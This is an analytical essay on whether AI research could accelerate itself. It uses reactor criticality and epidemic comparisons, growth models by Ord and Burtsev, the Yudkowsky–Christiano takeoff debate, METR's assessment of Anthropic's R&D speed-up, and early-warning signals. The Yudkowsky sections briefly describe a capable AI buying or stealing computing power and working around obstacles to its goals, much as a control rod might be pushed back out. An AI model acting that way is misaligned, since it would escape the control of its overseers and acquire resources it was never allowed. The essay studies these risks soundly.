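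## Delays in the AI research loop and the reactor comparison

The multiplication factor determines whether gains in AI research grow or fade. How fast they grow also depends on how long each gain takes to help produce the next. Delayed neutrons slowed the growth of the chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1 enough for people to control it by hand, and the slow steps in AI research could have a similar effect.

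### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter loops

Many economic models of AI research treat progress as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately raises the rate of the next. If doubling capability always more than doubles the rate of improvement by some fixed margin, such a model predicts infinite capability by a definite date. In Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends on ignoring delays. Real improvements arrive in steps, as microphone feedback does. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the squeal gets louder in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

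Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. In a continuous model, it reaches infinity after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability remains finite on every date.

Reaching infinity therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, and it isn't enough for each loop to be shorter than the last. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. About 12,000 loops would fit into the first ten years, but the total time grows without limit as loops are added, so capability never becomes infinite, even if every loop multiplies it enormously. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many loops fit into about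 101 years, and even tiny, shrinking gains in each loop could then make capability infinite.

Timing a few loops would not be enough to distinguish these two schedules. The tenth loop takes 36.5 days on the first schedule and 35.7 on the second. After a thousand loops, which take more than seven years, the two are still less than three months apart. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the trend continues. A return to research above one, the threshold economists have been trying to estimate, is some evidence for an explosion but not proof. He would also ask whether the return is rising, and how quickly and how far the loop can shorten.

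The measure can also mislead. An AI system that fails one task in ten completes about ten tasks between failures, and one that never fails has an infinite score. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because a system with an infinite horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests but might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity.

In practice, loops probably can't shrink to nothing. Suppose each loop improves capability by 50 percent, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum loop time, capability reaches infinity after ten years. If no loop can take less than a month, growth eventually becomes exponential, at about 130-fold a year, and capability at the ten-year mark is about 650,000 times its starting value. The minimum keeps capability finite but does little to make the process manageable.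 Ord warns that even a plain tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the part of post-training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. Companies could take much of this information from their own project records. They wouldn't need an agreed unit of capability, but they would need a common definition of when a loop starts and ends. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can use a new model in its research long before it releases it. A shorter generation time doesn't show whether the multiplication factor is above one.

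### The speed limit set by a delay

Burtsev has calculated how much a delay limits growth in his model. Suppose that a research programme gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. The lead fades because further progress gets harder, but it also speeds up later research after a delay τ:

dξ/dt = −hξ(t) + hRξ(t − τ)

Here R is the AI reproduction number and h measures how quickly research, at its current pace, makes further progress harder. If the lead grows as e^(λt), the equation becomes

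λ/h + 1 = R e^(−λτ)

As research speeds up, h increases and the term λ/h becomes negligible. The growth rate λ then approaches ln R/τ, a limit it can't exceed however many people and chips a company adds. The doubling time at this limit is τ × ln 2 / ln R, the same formula as for an epidemic with a generation time of τ. With a half-year delay, a lead doubles at best every 3.6 years if R is 1.1, every six months if R is 2, and every 2.6 months if R is 5.

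The table gives doubling times for an R of 2. At an h of 1, a year's work makes further improvements 2.7 times harder to find. At an h of 10, this takes about five weeks, and at an h of 100, less than four days.

| h (per year) | Doubling time with a half-year delay | Doubling time with a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 34 days |
| 100 | 6 months | 10 days |

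Cutting the delay from six months to a week roughly halves the doubling time when research is slow, but divides it by about 18 when research is very fast. A company with plenty of AI researchers would therefore gain most from a shorter delay.

The half-year delay is Burtsev's assumption. He also uses 0.3 years for closed laboratories and a full year for rival blocs of countries. At an R of 2, the shortest doubling time would then be 3.6 months for the laboratories and a year for the blocs. Other limits, such as research that can't be done in parallel, could slow growth before the delay does.

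### Removing a slow step

AI research contains many loops with very different delays. The slowest depend on better chips. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits, could take decades. Better pretraining takes months to have an effect because a company has to train a new model. Post-training can avoid that wait because it changes an existing model. The fastest loops improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. An AI system can revise the scaffold in seconds.

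A reactor passes prompt critical when its prompt neutrons can sustain growth without the delayed ones. AI research would reach the equivalent point if its fast loops reached a multiplication factor of one without new chips or pretraining runs.

Suppose that some gains feed back quickly, through better tools and post-training, and others take a year. Let F be the size of the later gains that each gain causes through the fast loop, and S the size of those that it causes through the slow loop. If only the delays limit the pace, the growth rate λ satisfies

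F e^(−λf) + S e^(−λ) = 1

where f is the length of the fast loop in years. The table uses invented values for F and S.

| F | S | Doubling time if the fast loop takes a week | Doubling time if the fast loop takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 50 days | 7 days |
| 1.2 | 0 | 27 days | 4 days |

Raising S from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the doubling time by about a third. Adding 0.2 to F instead cuts the doubling time to 50 days, or to seven days if the fast loop takes one day. As in a reactor, the length of the fast loop makes little difference while F is below one, so the growth rate before the second threshold is almost no help in predicting the rate after it.

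The total multiplication factor is 1.2 in both the first and last rows, but a lead doubles at least ten times as fast in the last row because no gain has to wait a year. That row would apply if AI systems found a way to upgrade existing models so thoroughly that companies no longer needed to pretrain new ones. The delayed share of neutrons depends on the fuel, so reactor operators can't remove it by working harder, whereas companies and their AI systems are trying to cut the delays in AI research.

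But fast loops may run out of improvements. Ord thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would be very unlikely to improve without limit if the model inside stayed the same. METR's experiment, in which AI agents soon exhausted the easy ways to speed up training, fits this view. F might then rise above one only briefly, and the burst would end much as a pulse in a TRIGA reactor ends when the hot fuel lowers k. A new pretrained model could set off another burst. The damage from the first burst would depend on how far capability rose before the easy gains ran out.

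### Yudkowsky's reactor

The best-known user of the reactor comparison is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic. His 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses Chicago Pile-1 to argue that a regular, repeating process can still change abruptly. Adding one layer of uranium, or pulling a control rod out another foot, could raise k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. He called the comparison with AI "inexact" and noted that each fission is much like the last, whereas a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He thought it might still make sense to ask how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average.

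Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this into three scenarios:

- **k below one.** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If an AI system invests a million units of work in itself and the return is the natural logarithm of the work, it gets back about 14 units. Reinvesting those adds almost nothing, and progress fizzles out.
- **k slightly above one.** AI systems join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually as they do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy could double every month to every year.
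- **A prompt k well above one.** An AI system improves its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky calls such a system "prompt critical".

He used human evolution to argue for the third scenario. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not seem to get exponentially harder to reach. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, but an AI system might. This is weak evidence about present AI research, because natural selection and engineering search in different ways. Current, more direct estimates of returns to software research range from well below one to well above it.

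A footnote in the 2013 report states that the comparison is not meant as an argument by analogy. The report also warns that researchers shouldn't expect the precision Fermi had. One of its reactor figures looks wrong. It gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for a pile with a prompt factor of 1.0006, but the doubling time in a graphite pile would be about 1.2 seconds. The correction does not affect the report's point about delayed neutrons.

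Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the pile in online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time mainly to argue about safety. Chicago Pile-1 had no containment building and hardly any of the inspections or rules now associated with nuclear safety. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, it did no harm because Fermi knew in advance how it would behave, and inspectors with a handbook would have been little use to a team that did not understand the bricks.

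### Fuel, neutrons and capability

One objection is that a reactor has two variables where the simplest models of self-improving AI have one. In a pile, the arrangement of uranium and graphite sets k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. At low power, the number of neutrons doesn't affect k, so Fermi could set k at 1.0006 and it stayed there while the neutrons multiplied. In the simplest AI models, capability determines its own growth rate. A fire may be a closer comparison, because burning produces the heat that keeps it going.

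The objection is correct about those models. If capability A improves at a rate proportional to A^r, with r constant, there is no threshold to cross, and so nothing that corresponds to adding the 57th layer to the reactor. From the start, the proportional growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one.

A second variable restores the threshold. The obvious candidate is the share of research that AI systems can do, which could push the multiplication factor, k, past one as it rises. Burtsev's model has something similar, because the fraction of each gain that reaches the next system rises with capability. But in that model capability itself raises k, whereas people raised k in Fermi's pile by adding bricks. Steam at Chernobyl similarly raised k as the reactor's power grew. The opposite effect, in which heat lowers k, resembles research getting harder. The reactor comparison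 therefore works better for a reactor at high power, where the chain reaction itself changes k, than for Fermi's pile at half a watt.

Reactor control methods are harder to apply to an AI system that raises its own multiplication factor, because the factor doesn't stay constant between steps as it did in Fermi's pile. Yudkowsky adds that uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, whereas a capable AI system might look for ways around an obstacle to its goals. Whether it would depends on what it was trying to do, which reactor physics doesn't help predict.

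### Christiano's case for gradual change

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the heir to Hanson's side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of any technology is usually easier to build than the best version. If many people want powerful AI, he argued, someone will build a weaker system first, and that system will already change the world a great deal. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now.

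Reactor piles with a k of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly identical but end up in very different states, so the reactor looks like a counterexample. But the difference takes time to appear, and the delay in each loop determines how long. In a research loop with a half-year delay and a reproduction number of 1.001, a lead would take at least 350 years to double, so passing one would be almost imperceptible. A sudden takeoff would require the reproduction number to rise far above one within a few loops, or the fast loops to become self-sustaining.

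Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how quickly that could happen. Christiano's argument is strongest when many companies compete, because each has a reason to sell every useful intermediate system. It is weaker if a company uses its best systems internally and removes a slow step before anyone outside sees the result.

If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* offers the human brain as evidence that small changes can have large effects. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Language models have already grown far more than that. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That growth, equal to about five fourfold enlargements, brought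 large gains in ability but no runaway improvement. This somewhat favours Christiano's view, although a later enlargement or a different design could still cross a threshold.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems which surpass people would be deadly whether they arrived quickly or slowly, so their main case doesn't rest on speed. They think the possibility of thresholds mainly means that governments have less time to act.

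### The missing theory

When the 2008 essay appeared, readers objected that Fermi had a precise theory of the pile and Yudkowsky had none for AI. One reader thought the story, if anything, favoured Hanson, who at least claimed to have a theory behind his forecast. Another replied that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model that could quantify his prediction.

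In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can model AI "even a fraction as well" as Fermi understood chain reactions, and they treat this as a reason to stop. In an invented dialogue, one character asks why he should worry about adding bricks when scientists can't agree on where the danger begins. The other answers that if many leading scientists fear an explosion and can't calculate when it would start, their disagreement is a reason to stop adding bricks.

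That is a good argument for caution if there are independent reasons to think a dangerous threshold exists, but it doesn't provide those reasons. Physicists knew from experiments that each fission released more than one neutron before they worried about the size of the pile. For AI research, the corresponding question is whether each gain produces more than one later gain of the same size, and the published estimates don't settle it. While the threshold is unknown, a confident forecast of an explosion is as hard to defend as a confident denial.

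A good theory can still leave out something important. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released about three times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in its fuel would stay inert. They knew far more about their bomb than anyone knows about the AI research loop. AI researchers can at least start by measuring how long each loop takes and how much of a gain survives it. Ord cautions that small differences near a threshold can change the outcome completely, and current measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

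## What early 2020 does and does not say about noticing an AI acceleration

In public debate, people have compared AI with the COVID-19 pandemic more often than with a reactor. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, brought the comparison to a huge audience with an essay on X, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and said that everything had changed three weeks later. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

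Shumer's evidence came mostly from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. The longer version of his essay, which Business Today's *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming* quotes, also covered the use of AI in AI research. OpenAI had reported that its engineers used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug that model's training. Shumer concluded that AI could now contribute meaningfully to its own improvement.

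The essay had 75 million views by X's count, according to Read in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*. Read thought it succeeded mainly because X's users were in the mood for something frightening about AI.

### What the critics disputed

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, replied that AI is not an epidemic to wait out, and that people's panic in 2020 was badly judged even for a pandemic. These objections concern Shumer's tone and advice, and do not settle whether he was right about the growth.

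Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He pointed out that METR's time horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, and that the tasks are all coding. The trend is still informative if the threshold stays at 50 percent, just as a case count that always misses the same share of infections still gives the right doubling time. The restriction to coding is a stronger objection to Shumer's claims about lawyers and accountants, but a weaker one to his claim about AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code.

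The comparison also uses an outbreak that we already know became a pandemic. Someone who had urged people to prepare for catastrophe in spring 2009 would have sounded much like Shumer, but swine flu turned out to be mild. Real disasters and false alarms can both have a phase when they seem overblown.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, compares forecasters' track records, which are better evidence than the feeling of being early. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, and found that all but one were wrong. But Bregman chose both men after he knew how their forecasts had turned out. A fair test would include everyone on each side who made a checkable prediction.

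### An alarm that everyone hears

Shumer thought most people would notice too late. Yudkowsky had made a more general argument nine years earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He predicted that there would never be a moment when everyone could see that everyone else agreed human-level AI was close.

He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when the students began to cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 percent of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so people stay calm and glance at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke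 is, because most alarms are false. It works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no alarm. The first impressive task a machine masters is usually one that was easier than people had thought, so sceptics can always explain it away. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go and the Turing test among the signs people once proposed. AI has passed them all, and few people took any of them to mean that human-level AI was imminent. Even leading researchers can misjudge their own field, and people outside the leading team know less still. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

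The events of 2020 partly support Yudkowsky. Most governments did little after WHO formally declared an emergency, and many acted only once its director-general used the word "pandemic", which everybody heard. By then Italy had a large outbreak, so governments also had better evidence. One reader of the essay commented that people leave when an alarm sounds mainly because they have practised since childhood. That explanation fits Taiwan and South Korea, which had learned from SARS and MERS, but not New Zealand, which acted early without such practice.

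AI companies have since tried to build alarms by setting thresholds in advance. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

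In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The alarm was open to dispute, as Yudkowsky had predicted. But the dispute was over whether a number was slightly below or above two, which is much narrower than the usual arguments about whether AI is progressing at all.

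### How much a reporting lag hides

In the early COVID-19 epidemic, infections grew about tenfold during a ten-day reporting lag. AI evaluations also have reporting lags. For example, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result in May. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, during a two-month lag. *METR Time Horizons* estimates tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which raises that factor only to about 1.5. By this measure, a government reading two-month-old AI results in 2026 is much better informed than one reading ten-day-old case counts in March 2020.

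That advantage depends on the doubling time. The table shows how much growth two lags would hide.

| Doubling time | Growth hidden by a two-month lag | Growth hidden by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 days | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |

A two-month lag would hide as much growth as the 2020 lag did only if the doubling time fell to about 18 days. The last row shows the effect of a tenfold speed-up on today's pace. If AI research did speed itself up, a publication schedule that is good enough now would become too slow.

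Some lags are already longer than two months. METR's judgement about the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is almost one doubling time at the present pace.

It also takes longer to notice that growth has sped up than to measure the current level. If the doubling time suddenly drops from eight months to four, capability is only 19 percent above the old trend two months later, and a rough measurement could easily miss that. After a year it is 2.8 times the old trend. When an epidemic that doubles every few days speeds up, it departs from its old trend within weeks.

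The best attempt so far to measure an AI acceleration needed about a year of data. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

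An outsider who used only public models could have missed the change. Three of the models that METR counted had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

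Epidemiologists can correct for cases that have not yet reached the data, because they know roughly how long reports take. But outsiders don't know how many unreleased models an AI company has or how good they are.

### When the tests run out

COVID-19 case counts levelled off when laboratories reached their testing capacity, while infections kept rising. METR's tests of AI models have a similar limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. If METR tested later models on the same tasks, their scores would cluster near the maximum and progress would seem to slow.

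METR did publish the limit, and "at least 16 hours" is much less misleading than a flat line of case counts. Health agencies could also look at hospital admissions and deaths. For AI, the nearest equivalent is what people achieve with it. METR researchers have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records probably lag further behind than deaths did, because someone first has to use a model, make a discovery and publish it.

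An index that combines many benchmarks is less likely to hit a ceiling, but METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

### Who has the numbers

The most direct evidence about the AI research loop is inside the laboratories. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

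Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. The second reason has no real counterpart in 2020. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which let laboratories everywhere make tests and did not make the virus spread faster. But publishing a training method might well speed up the AI development that people are trying to watch. His argument is weaker for summary figures, such as the size of the speed-up, which reveal little about how a company achieved it.

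Wuhan's officials also held the best data at first, but any country with tests could soon look for the virus in its own patients. An unreleased AI model normally stays on its developer's computers, so outsiders cannot collect their own data in the same way.

What companies do publish is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research tasks that Claude "leads" rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August, but it used its own models to rate them. In informal polls, staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

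METR had raised similar problems before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that only people at the leading project can see a breakthrough coming. The reaction to METR's findings gives him some support. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, although they follow AI more closely than almost anyone outside the AI companies.

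### A virus and a budget

Epidemiologists in February 2020 had several advantages that AI researchers lack. They had seen SARS, MERS and many influenza pandemics. They had something definite to count, infected people, even though the official definition of a case varied between countries and over time. They also knew that a virus needs people to infect, which let the UK's advisers calculate a worst case in which 80 percent of the population was infected. Nobody can calculate a worst case for AI in the same way, because there is no agreed unit of capability and no known ceiling.

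In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, argues that the main difference between the two is the ceiling on growth. COVID-19 followed a logistic curve because the world has only eight billion people, he says, whereas AI uses less than 1 percent of humanity's energy, which is itself a tiny fraction of the sun's output. But the sun's output sets only the most distant limit, and chips, money or ideas could run out much sooner. The first waves of COVID-19 in most countries also ended while most people were still susceptible, because people had changed how they behaved.

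Pedro Pavón makes nearly the opposite objection in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, arguing that COVID-19 is biological and spreads regardless of institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation and purchasing departments. But New Zealand and Taiwan show that institutions greatly affected the spread of the virus. He is right that adoption is slow, but a laboratory can use its own model for research without waiting for customers to buy it.

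By February 2020 most estimates put the virus's R between two and six, above the threshold of one, so scientists mainly disagreed about how fast it was spreading. Nobody knows whether the AI research loop's multiplication factor is above one. A doubled pace does not settle that, because even a loop below the threshold can more than double the growth that comes from outside inputs.

AI also grows because companies pay for it, which helps fund more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he covered. Growth in the total would speed up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic changed pace, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so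 Anthropic would make up more of the total over time. For example, if two companies with equal revenue grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. Growth in case counts can speed up in the same way while a new variant of a virus replaces a slower one.

People choose to pay for this growth, so they can also stop it. A lockdown takes more than a week to show up in case counts, since people already infected go on to fall ill. A company can halt a training run the same day. A warning about AI could therefore come later than one about a virus and still be useful, if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. METR still found his company moving at about twice its earlier speed in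 October.

### What to make of the comparison

The one lesson to take from comparing AI today to Covid-19 in February 2020 is that when a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its present size is a poor guide to its size a few years later. The comparison is not evidence that any particular quantity is doubling, so it is worth asking what is growing, who measured it and how old the figures are. "AI is improving" could refer to METR's time horizons, a company's revenue or one person's experience of building apps, and these may grow at different rates.

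The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who turn to history when they are uncertain tend to pick stories that end reassuringly. The pandemic story also has a reassuring ending, even though Shumer used it to alarm people, because vaccines arrived within a year and offices reopened. Nothing guarantees that AI will follow the same course.

Shumer mostly recommends modest steps, such as saving some money, avoiding new debt and spending an hour a day trying AI tools. These are sensible even if he is wrong about the timing, much as buying tests was in February 2020. Giving up a degree or a career would require much stronger evidence about the particular job. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* notes that factories took decades to reorganize around electricity and that fewer than one in five US businesses had adopted AI. Such slow adoption gives accountants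 and lawyers time to adjust, but it does little to slow research inside AI companies.

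## Whether an AI takeoff would show critical slowing down

Critical slowing down could give an earlier warning than the comparison with early 2020, which is about growth that has already begun. A system nearing certain thresholds recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances before anything starts to grow. In theory the AI research loop should slow down in the same way, but measuring this would probably take decades, and the loop could reach the threshold within a few years.

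### Why a lead should fade more slowly

Suppose that a lucky discovery puts a research programme slightly ahead of its expected path. In Burtsev's model, the lead fades while the AI reproduction number, R, is below one, because AI feedback makes up for only part of the growing difficulty of research. If the lead shrinks as e^(−μt), his characteristic equation becomes

1 − μ/h = R e^(μτ)

Here μ is the recovery rate, τ is the feedback delay and h is the rate at which research gets harder. Without feedback, R is zero and μ equals h. When R is one, μ is zero, so the lead neither grows nor fades. Near the threshold the solution is approximately

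μ ≈ h(1 − R)/(1 + hRτ)

Halving the distance between R and one therefore roughly doubles the recovery time, 1/μ. Burtsev's equation implies critical slowing down, though he does not mention it.

The table uses Burtsev's half-year delay and two values of h. The slower, 1/12 a year, comes from his starting values. The faster, 2.5 a year, is a rough guess at the present pace, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues. If research inputs triple every year while algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, the growth in inputs must just offset the growing difficulty that feedback does not cover. Then h(1 − R) equals ln 3, or about 1.1, and an R of 0.56 gives an h of 2.5. The last two columns add independent random pushes, which Burtsev's equation leaves out.

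| R | Recovery time, h = 1/12 | Recovery time, h = 2.5 | Variance, h = 2.5 (no feedback = 1) | Correlation between half-yearly readings, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 years | 0.4 years | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 125 years | 8.6 years | 4.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 1,250 years | 90 years | 45 | 0.99 |

Near the threshold, recovery slows, and variance and correlation rise, as they do in a lake. The slowing would also help distinguish two causes of faster progress, which the speed of progress alone can't do. Leads fade faster if a company doubles its people and chips, but near the threshold they fade more slowly if AI feedback strengthens.

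### A path instead of a resting point

Unlike a lake, AI capability has no resting point to return to after a disturbance. In the equations in Toby Ord's paper for Forethought, capability only rises, and Burtsev measures a lead against a path that is also rising. Nobody can observe the path AI would have taken without the disturbance, so researchers would have to estimate it from the same record, perhaps with a moving average. When a lead lasts for years, the average follows it and removes much of the signal.

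When a system follows a moving path, whether a gap between two paths widens or shrinks also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that capability A grows at a yearly rate of 2√A, which means that √A rises by one each year. One laboratory starts at 100 and another at 121. Ten years later they are at 400 and 441. The lead has grown from 21 points to 41, shrunk from 21 percent to about 10 percent, and stayed at one on a square-root scale.

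When a lake is near a resting point, its recovery rate doesn't depend on the scale of measurement, because a smooth change of scale multiplies every small disturbance by nearly the same constant. When AI capability is rising, that multiplier changes as capability grows, so the recovery rate can depend on the scale. Burtsev's scale is the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks at fixed prices. This choice makes the threshold well defined, but another reasonable scale could put it at a different date.

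### No second state to fall into

The threshold in Burtsev's model is closer to the epidemic threshold than to the lake's tipping point, where the clear state vanishes. As R rises to one, the rate at which leads fade falls smoothly to zero. Past one, leads grow, slowly at first, and no state vanishes. The epidemic threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, which *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) describes as a continuous, gradual transition.

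Recovery also slows before transcritical bifurcations, so an AI takeoff could show critical slowing down even without a second stable state. But slowing would not by itself show that a takeoff was coming, because a loop whose R peaked at 0.99 and then fell would recover very slowly from disturbances without ever taking off. There might also be no signal before the more dangerous threshold, at which the fast loops can sustain growth without new chips or pretraining runs. If the fast loops contribute 0.7 to R and the slow ones 0.3, R has already reached one. By the time the fast loops alone reach one, leads are growing rather than shrinking, so there is no recovery to measure.

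### A threshold that arrives too soon

Clarke and colleagues found that warning signals work only if a system responds at least ten times faster than its conditions change. In Burtsev's scenario with a gain of 3, R rises from 0.75 to one in under three years, but at an R of 0.75 a lead takes about 50 years to fade. The loop therefore responds about 18 times more slowly than its conditions change. Faster research wouldn't help, because it brings the threshold closer at least as quickly as it shortens the recovery.

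Burtsev's characteristic equation also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with how fast a lead fades. This assumption fails near the threshold, where leads fade very slowly, so the equation is least reliable where it predicts the strongest signal.

In some systems, warning signs can still appear when conditions change fairly quickly. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers raised a voltage at different speeds until a system began to oscillate strongly. Even at the faster speeds, correlation rose before the oscillations grew and was a better warning than variance. But that system fluctuated many times during the experiment, whereas an AI loop with a half-year delay would complete only two cycles a year.

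R could also jump past one without approaching it gradually first. In the same scenario, R is about 0.74 halfway to the ceiling. If a new architecture then raised the ceiling by 50%, R would immediately double to 1.49. Earlier measurements would look like those of an ordinary subcritical loop.

### Thirty years of readings

Even if conditions changed slowly enough, the record would be too short. Suppose R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at the faster pace, so the correlation between half-yearly readings rises from 0.56 to 0.89. The Michigan lake experiment used a window of 28 readings, which would take 14 years to collect here. The margins of error would be about 0.31 at the lower correlation and 0.18 at the higher one, so the ranges would overlap. They would separate only with about 62 readings per window, or 31 years, and comparing two windows that share no data would take 62 years.

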